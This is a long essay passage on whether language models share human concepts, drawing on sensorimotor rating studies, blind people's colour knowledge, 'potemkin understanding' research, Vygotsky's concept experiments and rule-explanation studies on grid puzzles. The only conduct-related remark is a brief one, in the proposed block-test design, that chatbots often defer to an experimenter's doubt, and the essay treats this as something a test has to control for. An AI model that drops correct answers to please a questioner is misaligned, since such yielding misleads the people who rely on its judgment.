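Similarity between whole objects doesn't show which aspects of a word's meaning a model has picked up. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined these aspects separately in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. One survey covered seven dimensions not tied to a particular sense or body part, such as whether the thing a word names is good or bad and how exciting it is. The other covered six senses (including the sense of what happens inside one's body) and actions with five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

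Xu and colleagues gave the same words and scales to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. They then asked whether a model's ratings agreed with one person's as well as two people's ratings agree with each other. On the following numbers of dimensions, they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Kind of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or body part (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
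| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a reasonable standard, but a model can meet it without resembling any one person. If the model's ratings are close to the average, they will usually be closer to one person's ratings than a second person's would be. The two kinds of dimension also came from different surveys with different scales, which may explain some of the drop between the first row and the second. The change of survey can't explain the further drop from senses to actions, since both were part of the same survey.

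PaLM and GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini also from images. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were. The correlation with people's average rating rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how much they experience something by sight, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine. For actions with the foot or leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Overall, the improvement was greatest on the dimensions most closely related to sight.

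This suggests that the images helped, though GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't made public. The comparison between the two Google models gives weaker evidence. In the 2025 version, how closely a dimension relates to sight accounts for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Gemini also learned from images, yet it didn't match people on any of the six senses.

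The instructions that the researchers reproduce ask the model how exciting "human beings think" each word is, so the model is predicting what people would say. A model that overestimates how much people use their torso in dealing with flowers is wrong about people's experience, but it may still call exactly the right things flowers. Whether it is also wrong about the concept of a flower depends on whether smelling and touching flowers is part of having that concept. Xu and colleagues think that having a concept like a person's probably requires considerable experience of this kind.

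### Tests on models of 2026

All the models in these studies are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Each model rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, sound and movement, as people had done in an earlier study. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better. The gap that Xu and colleagues found may therefore be smaller in recent models, although the surveys differ and an average over 14 dimensions can hide a low correlation on one of them.

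The same models did much worse when they could answer freely. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. They compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer for each noun. No model's correlation with people was above 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. A second experiment with 236 abstract words produced a similar gap, 0.33 against 0.91.

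Another language model sorted most of the answers into the four kinds, but when people re-sorted those of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the correlations rose by only 0.014 on average. The human figures are harder to interpret, because they compare one group's average with another's. A single person who gave only four answers per word would probably also fall well short of 0.97. The people in the first experiment answered in German, while the models received English translations. Still, the models consistently resembled one another more than they resembled people, which is hard to attribute to chance.

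Free associations are weaker evidence about concepts than they may seem. Two people might agree on which acts are unjust even if "justice" makes one think of a courtroom and the other think of the word "law". Chlapanis and colleagues have shown that models can rate a word's links to emotion or the senses fairly well when asked, but mention these links less often than people do in free association. Gemini Pro Vision's missing dimension for red may be a similar case.

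Image models can be excellent at recognising objects and still fail surprisingly at other visual tasks. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests that researchers gave to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers reported in February 2026 that the systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes. Such a model might agree with us about which photographs show dachshunds but be unable to tell which of two dachshunds is longer.

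### Colour words and people blind from birth

People who have been blind from birth learn colour words without seeing colours, so studying them can help show whether someone can have a concept without the perceptual knowledge that usually goes with it. In 1690, the English philosopher John Locke told a story about a blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought no definition could give a person the idea of a colour they had never seen.

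Blind people know much more about colour than this story suggests. According to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what causes things to have their colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour serves no purpose. We would expect this difference if blind people learned about colours from conversation, because people have reasons to mention that stop signs are red but few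 to mention the colour of a particular mug.

People can know an object's colour without using it to group things. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in one experiment named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not sort them by colour. In another experiment, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears larger than cows. Most cows outweigh most bears, so seeing animals, often in pictures, doesn't always help people judge their size.

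The blind participants had a concept of a tomato even though they didn't sort tomatoes by colour. They knew how a tomato feels and tastes and what to cook with it, and they called the same things tomatoes as everyone else does. If a model differs from people only in giving less weight to colour, that doesn't show that it lacks the concept either.

The word "red" is a harder case. A blind woman can apply it to ripe tomatoes and stop signs, but if someone hands her a shirt, she has to ask whether it is red. Putnam could not identify elms by sight either, but he could still talk about them. By the practice standard, she shares the concept of red with sighted people because she learned the word from them and accepts their corrections. If sharing a concept requires the same cognitive role, the answer depends on whether recognising red by sight is part of that role.

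Physicists have a concept of ultraviolet light although they can't see it, so a person can have a concept of a kind of light without the matching experience. Locke's defenders can reply that physicists think of ultraviolet by its wavelength, while sighted people think of red by how it looks. A blind person might likewise think of red as the colour that tomatoes and stop signs share. Her concept would then differ from a sighted person's even though both apply to the same things, as with "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle". Either way she has a concept of red, and the dispute is about whether it is the same as a sighted person's.

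These findings show that language can convey a surprising amount about a sense that someone lacks, but they only partly support the claim that language models share people's concepts. A blind person knows from touch and hearing what it is to perceive a property of an object, and has handled many of the things whose colours people describe to her. A text-only model has had no such experience, so a person's ability to do without sight doesn't show that a model can do without any senses at all.

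### How many agreements are enough?

Two people with the same concept will often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out, but they should almost always agree about whether something is a dog. We can therefore calculate how much evidence a long run of agreement provides, such as that between the person and the model whose answers matched on three hundred photographs.

Suppose their concepts diverge on a share d of all cases, which means that one includes an object that the other excludes. The chance that they agree on a randomly chosen case is 1 − d. If the cases are independent, the chance that they agree on all n of them is

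(1 − d)ⁿ.

| Share of cases on which the concepts diverge | Chance that 100 random tests all agree | Tests needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

If the photographs were a random sample, three hundred agreements would be just enough to make a divergence of 1% unlikely. They would be only weak evidence against a divergence of 0.1%, since the two would then agree on all three hundred about 74% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n agreements without an exception make a divergence of more than about 3/n unlikely, so more tests can lower the limit but never bring it to zero.

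The formula also doesn't account for mistakes. If blurred pictures and slips make two people with the same concept disagree on 2% of photographs, they will agree on all of a set of 100 only about 13% of the time. A single disagreement therefore doesn't prove that their concepts differ. The experimenter has to ask about that photograph again and look for a pattern in the disagreements.

The greatest difficulty is that the cases must be drawn at random from the right population. The biology teacher and her pupil agreed about every vertebrate, although "cordate" meant a creature with a heart to one and a creature with a kidney to the other. Among vertebrates d, the share of cases on which they disagree, is zero, so they would always agree however many fish and frogs the class examined. But most known animal species are insects, about which the teacher and the pupil disagree. If the class had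 drawn species at random from the whole animal kingdom, d would have been more than half, and the chance of agreeing on five in a row would have been at most about 3%.

Most photographs of dogs on the internet show ordinary dogs, and a model has probably learned from very similar ones. A random sample of these photographs is therefore a poor test of how the model would treat unfamiliar cases. The 1,854 objects that Du and colleagues used have a related limitation. They are common things that people name easily, so even 4.7 million choices among them can't show what a model would do with something nobody has a name for.

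An experimenter can do much better if she has an idea of how the two concepts might differ. If she suspects that a model calls things dogs because they are on a lead, she can show it a goat on a lead and a dog without one. She can learn more from a few such cases than from thousands of random photographs. If two concepts apply to exactly the same things, like the two triangle concepts, d is zero everywhere and no object will separate them. She then has to ask what else the model concludes after applying the word.

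## Language models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

An experimenter can ask a model what a word means, as well as which things it applies to. A good definition would normally persuade us that a person has the concept. But in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that language models often define a concept correctly and then get simple cases of it wrong. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

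### Which misunderstandings a test can rule out

When a pupil correctly answers a few questions about a concept, a teacher concludes that the pupil could correctly answer thousands more. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is reasonable because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the second line should have 8 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question is enough to reveal the mistake.

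To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An interpretation f marks each of them as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people have, right or wrong. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

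Every human misunderstanding gives a wrong answer somewhere in S, so a person who answers all of S correctly must have the right interpretation.

Suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways: as a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, as one with lines of 5, 8 and 5, or as any poem of three lines. A teacher asks a class whether a 5-8-5 poem about a motorway is a haiku. Only pupils who know the 5-7-5 rule will say no, so this single question is a keystone. Now suppose a model counts a poem as a haiku if it has three lines and mentions a season. It also says no, because the poem doesn't mention a season. It passes the test but would reject a 5-7-5 poem about a motorway that mentions no season, and accept any three-line poem about spring, whatever its syllable count.

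Mancoridis and colleagues use "potemkin" for a case that a model gets wrong even though it answered the keystone correctly. They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models can interpret a concept in the same ways as people. This condition is stronger than the argument needs. A model could misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, and the test would still work if it caught those misunderstandings too. But the test's writer has to know which mistakes to exclude. A quiz about trout and frogs is a keystone for "cordate" only if no pupil takes the word to mean a creature with a kidney. Teachers know from experience which mistakes pupils make, but they have no such experience with models.

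### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku, the analogy and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. The other 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something only because of what one has already put into it.

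The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked each model to define each concept and judged the answers themselves, accepting 94.2% of them. The models then had to use the concept in three tasks. For classification, they had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. For generation, they had to produce an instance that met further conditions, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield". For editing, they had to change or complete an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

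The table shows how often the models failed at each task, counting only concepts they had defined correctly. The figures for the three fields are averages over the seven models.

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All answers | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The error rates for classifying can't be compared directly with the others, because a model that guessed would classify half the examples correctly but would hardly ever produce a haiku. An error rate of 28% in classifying is therefore more than halfway to the 50% expected from guessing. The overall figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

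### A word to rhyme with "out"

One of the paper's examples concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked it to supply the missing last word of the third line in a four-line poem about a cat in winter. In the conference version, the first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", while the third broke off after "sitting". The model needed a rhyme for "out", such as "about", but it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

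Mancoridis and colleagues call this combination of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". That seems too strong. A person in a hurry might be misled by the nearby lines, since "soft" has the same vowel as "frost" and "lost" in most accents, and might admit the mistake as soon as someone asked. A person deaf from birth might define the scheme perfectly and have trouble finding a rhyme. GPT-4o had a similar handicap because it worked from written text, which doesn't directly show how words sound.

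One model correctly defined the sunk cost fallacy as continuing an effort only because of earlier investments. When asked to add a line that would make a writer commit the fallacy, it produced "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this." The line uses the right vocabulary by mentioning wasted time, but it gets the principle backwards, because the writer is giving up rather than carrying on.

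### Models that reject their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept may consistently apply a mistaken version of it, or it may give conflicting answers. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five instances and five non-instances of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in separate conversations and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later answers that they are not one, its answers conflict.

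On average, the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their examples. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on 52% of its game theory examples, about what random answers would produce. A model that accepts an example in one conversation and rejects it in another doesn't have a single interpretation f, right or wrong, so the formal argument describes it only roughly.

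People can have a concept and still be somewhat inconsistent in applying it. When people answered the same questions about penguins twice, they changed 12% of their answers, though those questions had no correct answer. Consistency also doesn't guarantee success. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, contradicted itself on 2% of its examples, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Yet R1 failed 52% of the edits, while V3 failed 36%.

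In another procedure, models answered questions from a general knowledge test. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also graded versions of those answers that it had deliberately altered to include a mistake. The grades were wrong 31% of the time.

In one case, a Claude model described two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people were third cousins. The children of two brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. But the model then marked its answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the 31% as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to detect its own mistakes. However, it is easy to lose count of generations,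 and doing so doesn't show that someone misunderstands what a cousin is.

### Objections to the scoring and the tasks

The paper doubles the error rates for classifying and for both kinds of self-checking, so that guessing gets a score of 1. Its score of 0.55 for classifying therefore means that the models got about 28% wrong. The doubling makes it easier to see how close a model is to guessing, but a reader can easily take 0.55 to mean that the models got most answers wrong. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the doubling and halves all the scores. But the scores for generating and editing were never doubled, so halving them understates the failure rate on those tasks, which was 40%.

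The post's author also objects that nobody gave the tasks to people, and guesses that people would fail less often than 20–30% of the time, but only a test could show this. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, such as offering "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. This is convincing for the examples they chose, but it doesn't tell us how people would do on the rest.

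Some of the game theory tasks look hard for anyone. In one, the model had to write a table of nine outcomes of which an exact number were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Sometimes all the payoffs also had to be different. A model that knew what Pareto optimality was could still fail by miscounting. One condition for symmetric games was that no payoff should appear twice, even across players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the players in a symmetric game exchange payoffs when they exchange moves, so every payoff of one player is also a payoff of the other. This affects at most seven answers, one per model, out of only 63 in that part of the study.

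For the psychological biases, models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as correct. A model that agreed with the one psychologist in the minority was therefore marked wrong. Disagreement about a borderline case is weak evidence of a different concept, as with the bookends that some students called furniture.

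One definition may also be too short a test, even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore calculated results for a longer keystone that included up to four correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten further questions right. The share of concepts that met this standard rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with all four classifications.

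The paper describes the improvement as modest, but the standard is strict. Someone who is right 90% of the time will get ten answers in a row right only about 35% of the time. The models' 19% is also higher than the roughly 4% we would expect if they got 28% of answers wrong on every concept. They probably grasp some concepts well and others badly, and a few examples help to tell which.

### Newer evidence

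The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well be able to find a rhyme for "out". *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a related gap. It compares how well models answer explicit questions about what characters in a story think or know with how well they apply those answers to the characters' behaviour. For example, a model might correctly state that a shopper doesn't know the crisps in a sealed packet are mouldy, but then predict that she will complain about them instead of buying them.

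On one set of stories, SimpleToM, the models did between 21 and 72 percentage points worse when they had to apply what they had recognised. On another, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at a task that involved applying its knowledge. Remedies such as asking for step-by-step reasoning partly closed the gap. A large gap on one test is therefore not a fixed property of a model, and the rates from 2025 may not hold for other tasks or newer models.

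### Adolescents who could use a word but not define it

People also memorise definitions that they can't apply, as the LessWrong post points out. If they do so often, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. In *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, Vygotsky objects to testing children's concepts by asking for definitions, because a child may only be repeating a definition she has learned. Her answer then shows how much she knows and how well she speaks, but little about how she uses the concept to solve a problem.

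Some adolescents in Vygotsky's block experiment had the opposite difficulty to GPT-4o's. They used a new word correctly but could define it only by listing blocks, so their definitions were narrower than the concepts they were using. Vygotsky described this as using a word as a concept but defining it as a complex. He found the same gap in adults and concluded that people can use a concept in their thinking before they can think about the concept itself.

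These adolescents would fail a test of definitions alone, while the models would pass it. If the test were only to choose the right blocks, the adolescents would pass, but so would any child with a pseudoconcept who happened to choose the same ones. Vygotsky also noticed that adolescents who used a new concept easily with the blocks had more trouble applying it to quite different things. So someone who can use a word correctly in one setting may not be able to in another.

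### Everyday and scientific concepts

In the next chapter of *Thinking and Speech*, "The Development of Scientific Concepts in Childhood", Vygotsky describes pupils who are more like the models. He distinguishes everyday concepts, which children form from their own experience, from scientific concepts, which they learn at school as part of a system, in social studies as well as physics. A child knows who her brother is long before she can say what a brother is. In a Soviet school of the 1930s, she would have learned the teacher's definition of a planned economy first and only later connected it with farms and factories.

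Vygotsky's colleague Zhozefina Shif compared the two kinds of concept in pupils in the second and fourth grades. She told them a story with pictures and had them finish sentences that broke off at "because" or "although". Some sentences, such as "The train left the tracks because…", were about ordinary life, and others were about material from social studies lessons. The table shows how many sentences the pupils completed successfully.

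| Sentence | Kind of concept | Grade 2 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | scientific | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| "because" | everyday | 59.0% | 81.3% |
| "although" | scientific | 21.3% | 79.5% |
| "although" | everyday | 16.2% | 65.5% |

Second-graders did better with social studies than with train accidents. Vygotsky explained that they had learned the scientific concepts with a teacher's help and could use them deliberately, whereas they used everyday concepts without thinking about them. He also claimed that progress with scientific concepts improves children's use of everyday ones. The figures fit this claim but don't establish it, since two years of growing up could have improved the everyday answers without any help from social studies.

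By Vygotsky's own theory, the test has a weakness. He thought the main danger with scientific concepts was verbalism, in which a pupil learns the words but can't connect them with anything concrete. He wrote that a teacher who tries to teach a concept directly achieves only "a mindless learning of words". A pupil who has learned only the words might do very well on Shif's sentences about social studies by remembering how the teacher had finished them. A language model would probably do well too, since it learned by predicting how text continues.

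### Are models like these pupils?

The sunk cost answer is close to what Vygotsky meant by verbalism. The model could state the principle and knew which words go with it, but it failed to connect the principle to what someone committing the fallacy would say. Verbalism also supports the LessWrong post's objection, because it shows that people too can give the right definition and fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that teachers know about this weakness and also ask for examples. That reply would defend their formal argument, but it wouldn't justify using a definition alone as the keystone.

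The comparison with Vygotsky's pupils has limits. The models could often apply the concepts, since they classified nearly three quarters of the examples correctly and produced a suitable example in 60% of cases. A lack of concrete experience also doesn't explain all their mistakes. The pupils might never have seen a planned economy at work, but a haiku consists of words, and a model's training data probably includes thousands of haikus. Mistakes about haikus more likely come from difficulty with syllables and sounds.

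Vygotsky expected verbalism in concepts that children learn at school, and expected children to use everyday concepts correctly but struggle to define them. The models showed verbalism with everyday concepts too. GPT-4o correctly defined an uncle as the brother of a nephew's parent, but gave the wrong answer when asked whether a family contained an uncle and a nephew. The description mentioned two brothers, their mother and sister, and one brother's wife, but nobody who could be a nephew. Whereas a child learns "uncle" by meeting uncles, a text-only model learns it by reading, just as it learns "Pareto optimality", so it has no separate set of everyday concepts to connect its definitions to.

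But models don't learn words mainly from definitions. Vygotsky discusses the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who taught village children and found that explaining a word like "impression" only replaced it with other words they didn't understand. Tolstoy thought a child should hear a new word in one sentence she otherwise understood, then in another, until she felt the need to use it herself. Vygotsky replied that direct teaching can work if the teacher treats it as the beginning of the child's learning. A model in training also meets each word in many sentences, which is closer to Tolstoy's method than to the lessons Vygotsky blamed for verbalism. Unlike Tolstoy's pupil, though, the model never needs the word for a purpose of its own.

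Experimenters can check how much a model relies on these encounters by giving it an invented word. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) set four models problems about family relationships, using either familiar English words or invented ones with explicit definitions. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, all four did better with the familiar words, though one was nearly perfect anyway. Letting them write out their reasoning often narrowed the gap. For an invented word, the models had only the definition, whereas for "uncle" they could also draw on what they had read about uncles. Because they did worse with the definition alone, they are unlike a pupil suffering from verbalism, who has little else.

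## Language models given new words and new rules

Vygotsky used nonsense words because adults have already fixed what familiar words apply to, and this hides how a child generalises. Language models have had even more help than children with familiar words, so researchers studying how models generalise have given them invented words, new puzzles and the orbits of imaginary planets.

### Training text and adult speech

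Training text shows a model which things people apply a word to, as adult speech does for a child, but it also contains explanations. Adults seldom tell a toddler what makes something a dog, whereas training text includes dictionaries, zoology textbooks and arguments about whether a wolf-dog cross counts as a dog. When a model explains why a jackal isn't a dog, it may be repeating both the answer and the explanation from its training text.

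A model's training text also covers far more cases than adults name for a child. The model has probably read about every dog breed, so an experimenter will struggle to find a dog that the text hasn't already classified.

The child gets more help in another respect, because adults respond to what she says. *LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) describes a small girl, Amara, who wakes up and says something like "duck". She may be complaining about her nappy, but her grandfather takes her to see the ducks, and she learns what the sound brings about. The ZPD is Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things a child can do with an adult's help but not yet alone. A model learning to predict text gets no such response. If it guesses "duck" where the author wrote "yuck", training adjusts its weights, but the rest of the text stays the same. Later training on people's ratings is more like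 a conversation, since people react to what the model wrote, though a rating of a whole answer doesn't show which word was wrong.

### Wallis on "primitive thinking"

Wallis argues that language models do what Vygotsky's circle called primitive thinking. On this account, educated adults think about things and the kinds they belong to, while primitive thinkers think in practices, familiar sequences of activity such as building a shed or going to see the ducks. They decide what to do next by recalling what came next last time. Wallis believes a model does much the same when it continues a text.

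He takes an example from Soviet research. Psychologists showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which of them could share a name. The man refused to call different objects by the same word. When they suggested that the hammer, saw and hatchet were alike, he said the log belonged with them. They pointed out that the other three were tools, and he replied that people with tools still need wood to build anything.

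Wallis also describes a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a maze. It stores sequences of its own behaviours, such as going north, going west and eating. To reach food, it finds a stored sequence that began like its current one and ended in eating, then does the next behaviour in that sequence. It has no map and no representation of a goal. Wallis thinks that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that plays chess quite well, may likewise be completing a list of moves without reasoning about the pieces.

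Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, also distinguishes detecting something from recognising it. Someone could attach a light sensor to a telescope so that a lamp comes on when Venus appears as the evening star. The lamp would be on whenever an astronomer would say Venus is visible, but only the astronomer has a model of the world with planets in it. Similarly, a child who brings a slab whenever a builder shouts "slab!" might at first respond correctly to the sound without thinking of slabs as a kind of thing.

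These examples show that a system can behave sensibly by continuing sequences or reacting to signals, but not that language models work this way. Wallis designed his robot to complete sequences, so we can learn little from it about how a network came to play chess. He offers no experiment on language models. The network trained on Othello moves is some evidence against his view, since its internal states carried information about the board.

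If models thought like the peasant, they should often group objects that people use together, forming the groupings Vygotsky called collections. In the odd-one-out experiments, however, models grouped objects largely by kind. Wallis could reply that most writers went to school, so sorting things into kinds is one of the practices models have learned to continue. That may be true, but then a model would count as a primitive thinker whichever answer it gave. The peasant's answer also isn't good evidence that people like him can't sort by kind, since he accepted that three of the objects were tools but thought a builder would need the log too.

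Wallis's account of where words get their meaning also contains a tension. He grounds practices in the activities of an agent with a body, and explains notorious AI advice to put glue on pizza by saying that models have never tasted glue. This leaves it unclear what activities a text-only model has. Wallis answers that it performs the social practice of convincing people. This may fairly describe some chatbots, but it doesn't tell us which objects a model will pick out with a word it has never seen.

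### Giving the blocks to a model

Giving Vygotsky's blocks to a language model wouldn't be hard, but arXiv, where much of the research on these models first appears, seems to have no study that does it. Someone may have published one elsewhere.

The experimenter would need new words and a new rule. Books and articles have long printed the words on the 22 blocks and what they mean, so a model may have read that a mur is tall and small. If she described a block as "green, triangular, tall, narrow", she would be separating height from width for the model, which the children had to do themselves. Colour and shape also stop being distracting when they are just two words in a list. Photographs would avoid both problems, but image models have been bad at comparing lengths, and she might end up testing that instead.

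The correction test could then proceed as it does with a child. But a model that clears away all its triangles may only be deferring to the experimenter, as chatbots often do. To check this, she could express the same doubt in other conversations but turn over a triangle that does have the right name. A model that follows the evidence should then keep its group. Unlike Vygotsky, who couldn't take a child back to the moment before a correction, she can restart a conversation from any point. She could therefore give the same model the same correction a hundred times and count how often it behaves like Anna and how often like Ben.

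### How many apples are "bnik"?

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) used examples to teach models the invented word "bnik", which describes how many of a group of objects someone has. For instance, if Alice has 3 of 10 apples, she doesn't have bnik of them, but if she has 10 of 15, she does. The model then has to say whether 10 of 20 is bnik. The two examples fit both "more than five", which makes the answer yes, and "more than half", which makes it no. In the experiment, the models received ten positive and ten negative examples before each question.

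The researchers measured how complex a meaning was by counting the operators in the shortest formula for it. If x is the number of apples Alice has, "less than 5" is x < 5, which has one operator. "Between 5 and 10" is (x > 5) ∧ (10 > x), which has three, because the sign for "and" also counts. They tested four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families on 18 meanings at each level of complexity. Average accuracy fell from 90% with one operator to 74% with five for Qwen2-72B, the largest model, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2-9B. Guessing would have given 50%.

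People also find concepts harder to learn when the shortest formula for them is longer, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models have a similar bias towards simplicity. But a learner that has no rule, and gives each new amount the same answer as the most similar example, might produce the same results. It would do well on "less than 5", where it can go wrong only near a single cut-off, and worse on a meaning with several cut-offs. So we can't tell from the falling accuracy whether the models were looking for a simple rule or comparing new amounts with the examples.

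The study also shows why accuracy poorly separates concepts that are almost coextensive. If "bnik" means "more than 5 but not 7", a model that has learned only "more than 5" will be wrong about just one number between 0 and 100, so an experimenter would have to test it on 7 to detect the difference. When two meanings were this close, Wang and colleagues discarded the more complex one. That made sense for their purposes, but such pairs would be the most interesting ones for ours.

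The models answered one question at a time and got no feedback on their answers, so the experiment can't show how they respond to a counterexample. The experimenter could easily test this by correcting one answer after a model had judged twenty amounts, then checking whether its judgments of similar amounts also changed.

### Asking models for their rule

The children in the block experiment had to explain their choices. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to do the same for their answers to puzzles. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a collection of 480 problems built around 16 ideas, such as "inside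 and outside" and "top and bottom". ConceptARC is simpler than the first collection of such puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to return the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule fitted the example pairs and whether it expressed the idea the puzzle's designers intended. They also had people's rules from an earlier study of the same puzzles.

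In one puzzle, the highest and lowest of several objects disappear. A person wrote a rule to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini, which had received the grids as rows of digits standing for colours, ranked the objects by size, broke ties by the digit for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gave the wrong result for the new grid.

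Another puzzle shows overlapping shapes, as if in a pile, and asks for the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A partly covered shape often has pieces missing, so this rule picks out the same shape as the designers' rule in the examples and in every test grid that goes with them. It could fail if the bottom shape were only slightly covered and a shape above it had holes. Claude has a principle, so it is more like the pupil who thought "cordate" meant a creature with a kidney than a child with a pseudoconcept.

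The table shows how many problems each solver got right and what kind of rule came with the correct answers. The models received the grids as text and could run code, whereas the people saw them as pictures.

| Solver | Problems solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit the examples | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
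| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The true difference could be much smaller, because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were unclear or missing. If all of those answers had relied on unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and excluding those answers gives 9%, but where the true figure falls between 9% and 26% can't be determined from the study.

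The difference in format also matters. Beger and colleagues found that objects, lines and squares came up more often in people's rules, while cells, rows and numbers came up more often in the models' rules. A person solving the puzzles from rows of digits might also notice that the larger digit always replaces the smaller one, but nobody has tested people this way. The researchers accept this, and reply that others had taken high scores on puzzles in this same digit format as a sign of humanlike abstraction.

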